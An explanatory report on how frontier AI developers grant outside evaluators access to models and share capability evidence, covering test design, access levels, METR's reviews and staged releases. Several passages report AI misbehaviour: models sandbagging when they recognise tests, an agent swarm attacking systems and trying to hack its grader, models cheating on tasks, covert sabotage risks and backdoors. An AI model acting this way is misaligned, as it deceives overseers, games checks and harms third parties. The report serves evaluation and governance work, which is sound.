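# Outside evaluators' access to frontier AI models, and how much capability information developers should share

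## What a developer decides when it lets outsiders test a model

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before releasing a new model, they usually test it for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Many also invite outside evaluators, who are people or organisations separate from the company, to test the model themselves or check the company's claims about it.

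Outside evaluators' access varies widely. Some have had a few days to send questions to a model over the internet, while others now work in a developer's offices on models the public has never used. Outside testing can catch problems the developer missed, and it gives the public more reason to trust the developer. But outsiders can leak trade secrets or misuse a powerful model, and working with them takes staff time and sometimes causes delays.

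*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weak points. AISI considers the science too young for outside testing to certify that a system is safe.

### One test from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would be harmful if misused. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of whether the model did the right thing with a particular request. The results can differ, because a model may be able to write an attack program and still decline to write one.

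AISI often uses a computer-security exercise called "capture the flag". Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, somewhere on a target computer, and the model has to find it. The example below is fictional and harmless, but it follows the steps AISI describes.

Suppose the worry is that a model could help an unskilled person break into an office network. The testers cannot try this on a real office, so they build a practice machine that holds nothing of value. They put a flag, the string PURPLE-TEAPOT-41, in a folder that only the administrator can open. Then they leave the administrator's password in an old log file, the sort of mistake real offices make. To succeed, the model must explore the machine, read the log, recognise the password, log in with it and open the folder.

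Most of the work comes before the model arrives. The testers write down in advance how they will score the attempts and what claims the results could support, because there is little time to debate these questions once a release date is near. They also ask some people to try the same task. If a professional needs ten minutes and a beginner needs an afternoon, the testers can compare a model's success with what people of different skill levels can do.

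A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers use scaffolding, software that passes the model's commands to the practice machine and returns the machine's output. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They reword the instructions, change settings, add a note-taking tool, and perhaps train the model further on similar puzzles. They do this on other practice machines, because tuning the model on the test machine would inflate its score.

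The testers then run the test, say twenty times, and a program checks each attempt for the flag. Suppose the model finds the flag in thirteen attempts, and in four of the other seven it finds the password but never uses it. By giving partial credit for those four, the testers can see how close the model is to doing the task reliably, which matters more for the next model than for this one.

A score of thirteen flags out of twenty does not show that the model could rob a bank. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It uses them as a first tier of testing, which takes a few days. A worrying or surprising result triggers a second tier, which takes one to two weeks and includes more manual work. A third tier can take several weeks and involves experts who probe the model at length, and sometimes trials that compare people using the model with people using ordinary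 tools such as a search engine.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If the model had found no flags because it refused every time to help with break-ins, the test would have measured its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use) and left its ability unknown. A determined attacker might get past those safeguards, so AISI calls it essential that evaluators can also use a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained to answer every request.

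A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may do worse on purpose. One way to catch this is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought, partly to look for this behaviour.

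### Who does the testing

Some evaluators, such as AISI, belong to governments. AISI's American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which no other evaluator can do.

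Nonprofits do much of the remaining outside testing. METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), specialises in testing what models can do on their own over long tasks. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Commercial contractors have entered the field more recently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

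Developers can also give access to individual subject experts, such as chemists or virologists, who may never have designed an AI test. OpenAI gave a panel of them a helpful-only model and asked them to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves. They scored how much its answers would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. That judgement is hard to get from automatic scoring. But it comes from a few people trying a few things, so if they find no dangerous capability, that is weaker evidence than the same result from a large test suite that specialists have spent years building.

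Some outside assessors don't use the model at all. OpenAI has also asked assessors to review its methods and results when repeating the experiments would have required equipment that few outside the big laboratories have.

A recurring worry is that financial ties will compromise evaluators' independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, and some decline. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Neither rule removes the most obvious dependence, since an evaluator generally needs the developer's goodwill to be asked back.

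### Four choices inside the word "access"

A developer that gives outsiders access to a model makes at least four separate decisions: which model they can test, how deep their access to it is, what information they receive with it, and how much time they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups these into three by treating the choice of model as part of depth of access. This section separates the two because companies vary them independently.

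**The developer chooses which model the evaluator tests.** It may be the finished product that customers will use, a checkpoint (a saved version from some point in training), a helpful-only model, or an internal-only model, which the company uses but has not released. These can behave very differently even when they share nearly all their training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares an early version that had minimal safeguards with the version at launch, and the early one gave noticeably more help with things like planning attacks. An evaluator who saw only the launch version would have learned little about what the model could do without the safeguards added before launch.

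The developer decides how much of the model an evaluator can see and change. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, which is enough to run the test and count flags in the practice-machine example. Grey-box access adds limited views or changes, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal states, so an evaluator could look for signs that the model had recognised the practice machine as a test. None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Evaluators can work through an interface on the developer's own servers, known as API access.

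A developer also decides how long outsiders can test the model. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no time before release to more than twenty working days. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's own timings, that is enough for the automated tier and perhaps the start of the second, but not for the tier that takes several weeks.

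**What information, and to whom.** A developer may give an evaluator its internal test results, details of its safeguards or facts about the training data. It must also decide how much of this the public learns, which can be far less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, so readers had to take much of the assessment on trust.

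A developer can be generous on one of these four counts and strict on another. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement that gives Transluce access to raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, but bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of September 2026

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than fifty, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. ARC also tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and its preliminary conclusion was that GPT-4 probably could not. OpenAI described both exercises when it released the model in March 2023. Later releases followed the same pattern, in which outsiders test early versions and the company summarises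 the findings in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

Outside testing was slow to become routine. In May 2024 leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mention outside evaluations but ask companies only to consider the results "as appropriate". Around the same time, critics complained that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but, as far as public documents showed, had received no special access since. One exception was Google DeepMind, which gave several outside groups some weeks of black-box access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

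By the end of that year the complaint had changed. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that METR, Apollo Research and the firm Gryphon had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but objected that nobody else could corroborate the results. AISI had even published findings on five models without naming them.

Outside testers gained more access to models during 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and let biology and cybersecurity testers try the model with and without its safeguards. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed their write-ups before publication. But when Charnock and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, they found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators mostly had days for testing when they needed weeks.

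An accident in the summer of 2026 changed the argument over outside access. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Testing a finished model just before launch might not have caught this, because the trouble arose inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responded in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by committing to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems for a set period, and employee-like access means roughly the access that the company's own risk staff have, including to internal tools, documents and colleagues. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees.

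OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). By mid-October METR had a team at Anthropic. OpenAI named four embedded assessors in November, but several safety researchers told NPR that the terms fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

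### Weighing access against its cost

A simple comparison helps to show what these arguments are about. Granting a given kind of access is worthwhile when

p × H > q × M + D

Here p is the chance that the outside test improves a decision, for example by leading the developer to strengthen a filter or postpone a launch, and H is the harm that the better decision averts. q is the chance that someone abuses the access or that it leaks, and M is the harm that follows, beyond what the model's release would cause anyway. D is the cost of delay and staff time. Only what outsiders add to the developer's own testing counts towards p, so a developer convinced that its staff are better than any outsider at eliciting the model's capabilities will put p close to zero.

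The table works the comparison for two cases. Every number in it is invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

| | Safeguarded model, one week from release | Helpful-only model, never to be released |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a better decision | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| H, harm averted | 400 | 400 |
| **p × H** | **20** | **40** |
| q, chance of abuse or leak | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| M, extra harm if that happens | 5 | 3,000 |
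| D, delay and staff time | 4 | 6 |
| **q × M + D** | **4.1** | **66** |

In the first case access passes easily, 20 against 4.1, and staff time and delay make up nearly all of the 4.1. In the second it fails, 40 against 66, although the test is twice as likely to teach the developer something useful. That likelihood is higher because refusals no longer hide what the model can do, which shows the developer how strong the safeguards on the public version need to be. The chance of a leak is the same in both columns, and access fails in the second because M is larger.

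M differs so much because it counts only *extra* harm. A thief who steals an evaluator's login to the first model gets a product about a week before anyone can buy it, with its refusals and filters still working, so the theft adds little beyond the early start and some spoiled publicity. The helpful-only model has no release date, so all the help it gives a thief is extra. It will also answer questions that the public version refuses. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model to help with a cyberattack.

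M also depends on what the evaluator learns and what is already public. If the evaluator of the first model also learned how the company trained it, M would rise, because a leak would reveal information that releasing the model would not. M would fall for the second model if an equally capable system without safeguards were already free to download.

The developer can also change q. If the other numbers stay the same, access to the helpful-only model breaks even when q is about 0.011, or roughly one in ninety. Suppose the developer requires evaluators to work on site, on its own machines, and records everything they do. If that cuts q to 0.005 and raises D to 10, the cost comes to 25 and access becomes worth granting. Much of the dispute over outside testing is about whether such controls work and whether they hinder testing enough to lower p.

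The comparison also depends on whose harm the developer counts. Most of H falls on people outside the company, while the company bears all of D. Suppose that only 60 of the 400 units in the first case would reach the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would then weigh a benefit of 3 against a loss of 4.1, and a purely self-interested developer would refuse a test that is clearly good for everyone else.

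People who disagree about access mostly disagree about the size of these quantities, and they fall into roughly three camps. The first would keep the model inside the company and share evidence about it, because outsiders can check a developer's methods and results without holding anything dangerous. The second would match access to risk, with light outside testing for a minor update and deep testing for a model that is much more capable than the last. The third would give evaluators nearly the same access as employees, because outsiders can't ask to see problems they haven't been told about.

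## The case for keeping the model inside and sharing evidence instead

If a developer shares its evidence with outsiders but doesn't give them access to the model, they have less chance of improving its decisions (p in the comparison above). But a leak does less harm, and supporters hope the work costs less. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, make most of the arguments for this approach. Both also support hands-on testing in some cases, so neither would apply the strict position described here to every model.

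### Why a developer might keep outsiders off the model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessment can complement internal testing but not replace it, because developers know their models best. An outsider who sets a model up badly will get a low score, which makes the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the software around it condensed the record of its earlier steps, so that the model retained the important information. Testers whose software lacked this feature would have underrated its abilities.

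A developer's own tools don't always get the best performance from its model, though. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it used both its own software and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. With METR's software, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. With Codex, METR estimated that task length at under an hour. The comparison is rough because METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. OpenAI's remedy for poor set-ups is to send evaluators its advice on getting the best performance, which seems a better argument for sharing know-how than for withholding the model.

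Most outsiders also lack the computing power and engineers for some tests, especially those that retrain a model to find out the worst an attacker could do with it. OpenAI argues that outsiders who tried this would probably fall short of the worst case and teach the company little.

Outside evaluation also takes staff time. The people who can explain a model to an evaluator, or fix the evaluator's access when it breaks, are probably the same people who are finishing the model for launch. A three-week test must either delay the release while competitors carry on or use an early version that may differ from the final one. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing, and that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. It says these burdens are real but doesn't quantify them, so it is hard to say how often they would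 outweigh a useful finding.

Each organisation with a login is another route through which secrets can leak, and the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need.

### What outsiders can check instead

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a developer tested its model without rerunning the tests. The developer gives them its test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods. The reviewers ask whether each test measures the danger it is meant to. For example, a quiz on dangerous germs may only show that a model knows a lot of microbiology. They also look for gaps, such as tests that cover facts but not long plans, and recommend changes, ideally while the developer still has time to make them. The Forum concedes that reviewers will miss mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. In the practice-machine example, anyone who read only the scoring rules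 would miss a bug that recorded found flags as missing.

In a written attestation, the developer states that certain facts about the model are true. METR calls its version an assurance checklist. METR lists the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and the developer says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. One assumption is that the developer has not trained the model in a way that quietly lowers a dangerous ability. Another is that it has not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, since a model trained that way might keep deceiving but stop mentioning it. Evaluators who can only send questions to a model cannot directly see how the developer trained it, so they can learn things from an attestation that they would not learn from access to the model.

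METR first used the checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The public had less information, because METR redacted the checklist's specific wording from its published evaluation, according to Lucas Sato of METR. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR said it had not verified any of the assurances and had assumed they were true.

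These answers have more often accompanied testing than replaced it. When OpenAI gave METR updated answers about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR could also use the model and read its raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). The questions came from a pilot earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

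The most demanding substitute for model access is outside review of an unredacted risk report, in which a developer presents its argument and evidence about the risks of its current models. Anthropic tried this with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which argued that two Anthropic models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR the full draft, a copy marked with the planned redactions, and a critique by an internal team. METR sent back its checklist, asked for more detail on five points and interviewed an employee. It then listed its objections, graded by severity, and Anthropic revised the report. An earlier version of METR's review contained six significant objections and 17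 minor ones, while the published version contains three significant and nine minor. METR also said publicly that it thought the redactions were fair on balance.

### The gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's main example of methodology review is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone could download the weights, and OpenAI could not take them back. Attackers with the weights can train a model's refusals away, so OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version itself.

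Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on capture-the-flag exercises. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used the same training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

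The resulting model fell short of OpenAI's o3 on most of the biology tests and came close to it on the hacking tests. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

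METR reviewed this work from documents, which METR (2025) lists as an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on which the company had first tried the method. METR and other reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. OpenAI would consider a suggestion only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

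METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Several recommendations changed the experiments. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The result was especially important because this was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI switched to a corrected version of the test, because the earlier one had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again. METR also wanted the malicious training to resemble ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI had o3 plant errors in procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The model still did worse than the experts, which is more reassuring than the same result without the extra training.

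In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI explains why it turned down three suggestions from its reviewers:

- It would not give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, because it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA among its criteria despite the test's flaws, because no other test gave the same warning.
- It saw little use in a new comparison of refusals between open and closed models, because its closed models already refused almost none of the harmless stand-in tasks.

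An outsider can examine these reasons and disagree with them. OpenAI was less open about what "High" meant. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR pressed, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. I'd count this heavily against the exercise if it were the only check, because its purpose was to learn whether an attacker could push the model past a threshold that METR was never shown.

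The case also weakens the argument about infrastructure, because it shows that a developer can do the expensive training itself and still let outsiders test the result. Training the malicious version took OpenAI's computing power and engineers, but OpenAI had SecureBio test it afterwards. SecureBio found it generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and weaker than o3.

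### METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR another sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers eight ways the model might do lasting damage, such as secretly doing poor work on safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the evaluators read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. They also read a draft of an internal critique and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

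METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the argument. Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how that affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic also offered very little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

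Anthropic's private answers settled some objections. The company told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR a little less worried about that ability but a little more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. METR also had evidence from its own tests of how long a task each model could handle. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

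METR was harsher about Anthropic's broader risk report of the same month. One section argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought it could.

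METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero. Anthropic had also told respondents at the top of the form that it would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out, which may have nudged them towards ruling it out.

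Five of the 16 at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

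METR also objected to the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR said AI progress might speed up enormously before that point, for instance if models ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to support the report's conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed on this evidence alone. Reviewers can therefore reject a company's argument by reading documents, without using the model. But METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Judging whether the conclusion was true took evidence from people who had used the model, and much of that evidence would not exist for a model that a company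 never releases.

### What a reviewer of documents cannot see

A reviewer of documents sees only what the company chose to measure and write down. METR could criticise the staff survey because Anthropic had run it and shared the questions. If a developer never tests for an ability, its files will contain no bad results for it. The Forum also admits that documents describe how a developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

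METR has acknowledged how little it could confirm in the 2025 pilot. Anthropic gave it estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into the newer model, which mattered for judging how far the model's abilities might have jumped, but METR could not verify them directly. It had also hoped to interview several employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR said then that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

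One episode from the pilot supports both sides. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A few written questions led Anthropic to correct an error that could have made the chain of thought look more trustworthy than it was. But METR relied on Anthropic to check its own records and disclose the error, and a company with something to hide could have repeated its first answer.

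Timing is another weakness. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports took about three, seven and ten weeks. All three concerned models already on sale, so they did not delay a launch but also came too late to change one. When METR finished its review of the automated research section in late April 2026, the findings did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The reviews also did not save Anthropic's staff much work, since some of METR's questions led to several rounds of messages.

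Developers could give evaluators false evidence, but hands-on testing also depends on their honesty. METR used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max directly and still had to assume that OpenAI's assurances about the model's training were true. A false written answer is also risky for a company because its employees may know that it is false. METR asked Anthropic to let staff read the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic confirmed that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's criticisms of the pilot report. It thought more discussion would have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but preferred to publish promptly rather than wait for consensus.

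That reply works only where a developer submits to review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The Forum itself suggests that checking a developer's own work may be enough when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, but that a model near or past one may also need outsiders to test it with their own methods.

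## The case for matching access to risk

Supporters of graded access want the depth of outside testing to increase with a model's capabilities and with the recipient's ability to protect it. A developer that gave outsiders no access to any model would lose the kind of hands-on evidence that METR used to judge Claude Opus 4.6. If it gave them full access to every model, it would spend weeks of staff time on trivial updates and hand its most dangerous versions to organisations that might not be able to guard them.

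The comparison p × H > q × M + D helps show why both matter. In the earlier example, on-site work and logging cut the chance of a helpful-only model leaking to 0.005 and the total cost to 25, against a benefit of 40. Suppose the developer also used a secure building and security-cleared testers, which cut q to 0.001 but raised D to 100. The total cost would then be 103, far more than the test is worth. If a model had ten times as much at stake, with H at 4,000 and M at 30,000, the benefit would rise to 400. The total cost would be 160 with the lighter controls and 130 with the strict ones, so the extra security would be worth the expense.

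Skilled testers are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, and testing a minor update takes them away from testing dangerous models. The Forum also wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any.

### What each depth of access lets an evaluator do

Charnock and colleagues turn this idea into a detailed scheme. Their black-box access can include checkpoints, a helpful-only model that never refuses, the raw chain of thought and a switch that turns the safety filters off, as well as queries to the finished product. Evaluators can then ask the same dangerous question with the filters on, with the filters off, and of the helpful-only model, to see how much protection each layer adds. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so evaluators who find nothing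 may have tried the wrong ones. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

The output probabilities that come with grey-box access can greatly reduce the testing evaluators need to do. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and picks the right one 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers must ask about 900 times to estimate that figure to within three percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities needs to ask only once. The saving is smaller for a long task such as the practice-machine break-in, where no single word decides the outcome. Grey-box evaluators can also train the model on their own data to learn whether a little training reveals an ability that prompting did not. They can see how the safety filters responded to each request and view some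 of the model's internal signals.

With white-box access, evaluators can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the model's internal states to bring out behaviour that no prompt had produced. They can also train the model further towards a goal they choose, and attack the safety filters separately from the model. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. Deeper access also increases how much could leak through theft or a tester's carelessness.

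### What evaluators learn about the model

The scheme treats information separately from access to the model. It sorts what a company might tell an evaluator into four types and gives three levels of disclosure for each.

| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Topics and sources left out; risky topics included; subjects of later training | Share of the data with dangerous uses; how much of it slipped past the filters | Full breakdown of contents; how the company collected, filtered and generated data; controlled searches |
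| **How the model runs** | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and word choice | Design of the scaffolding, including how it filters outside sources |
| **Internal tests** | Brief statements about results, including any that conflict | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports, transcripts and tests of the safeguards |
| **Safeguards** | List of protections, known weaknesses and kinds of incident tracked | Design of the filters, their error rates and the thresholds at which they act | Direct use of the filters; data used to train refusals; rules on staff access |

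METR's checklist for GPT-5, which OpenAI answered with short confirmations, is at the minimal level for internal tests. At the substantial level, an evaluator told that a model scored 80% also learns whether the test had ten questions or a thousand. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator can read the transcripts and may find that the model failed because a tool broke.

Information can only partly make up for limited access. An evaluator who has read the whole training set may still miss a backdoor without access to the model's internals. An evaluator with three days cannot read a large archive, so a company that sets a short deadline gains little by opening its files. Offering output probabilities would help more, since they let evaluators reach a firm result with fewer runs.

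### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, which they link to standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only model, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | AL1 plus training on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and filter responses | AL2 plus full access to internal states, training towards the evaluator's own goal, and direct access to the filters |
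| **Training data** | Topics included and left out | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents and methods of collection |
| **How the model runs** | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | AL1 plus detailed settings | AL2 plus the design of the scaffolding |
| **Internal tests** | Brief statements | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| **Safeguards** | List of protections; design and error rates of the filters | Same as AL1 | Filter thresholds, safety training data and staff access rules |
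| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| **Might suit** | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk | A significant jump in capability | A large jump where the release decision depends on the evaluation, or any case where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

The names of the access levels describe their contents only roughly. AL1 is labelled as giving minimal information, yet it includes the design and error rates of the filters, which the paper's own scale counts as substantial. AL2 is labelled as giving substantial information but adds nothing about training data, because the researchers found no company that had disclosed more. They also describe AL1 as too short for designing new tests, although it has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. An evaluator who moves from AL1 to AL2 mainly gains the ability to train the model,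 access to its output probabilities and a proper account of the company's own tests.

A jump in capability could justify either AL2 or AL3, depending on whether the company will base its release decision on the evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today, because they can run the tests on their own servers and bind evaluators with confidentiality agreements.

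### Who gets the model, and in what order

A developer can also stage access by recipient, starting with its own staff, then government institutes and vetted private evaluators, then selected customers, and finally the public. Each later group is harder to vet or watch, so the developer can use what it learns from one group before admitting the next. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good example of staged access.

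Anthropic's employees were the first group to wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), signs during training suggested that it was unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

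Next, outside testers from government bodies and private groups examined the model for risks that included hacking, weapons and loss of control. METR and the research group Epoch AI both tested it before release. Anthropic also gave external reviewers more information than it gave the public about the model's unusually large gains. It said that human research explained the gains, but that the details were too sensitive to publish.

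On 7 April Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected customers and announced that it would not put the model on general sale. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Because Anthropic had vetted them, it monitored their use for signs of abuse but did not block suspicious requests.

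Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. These customers were chosen for what they protect, which doesn't show that they are good at measuring a model's risks.

The public got access on 9 June, when Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones, so a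 vaccine researcher would not also get a hacking tool.

Anthropic has since adjusted the boundary, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The November versions keep the same division. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Pogorelec (2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers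 its safeguards as strong as before.

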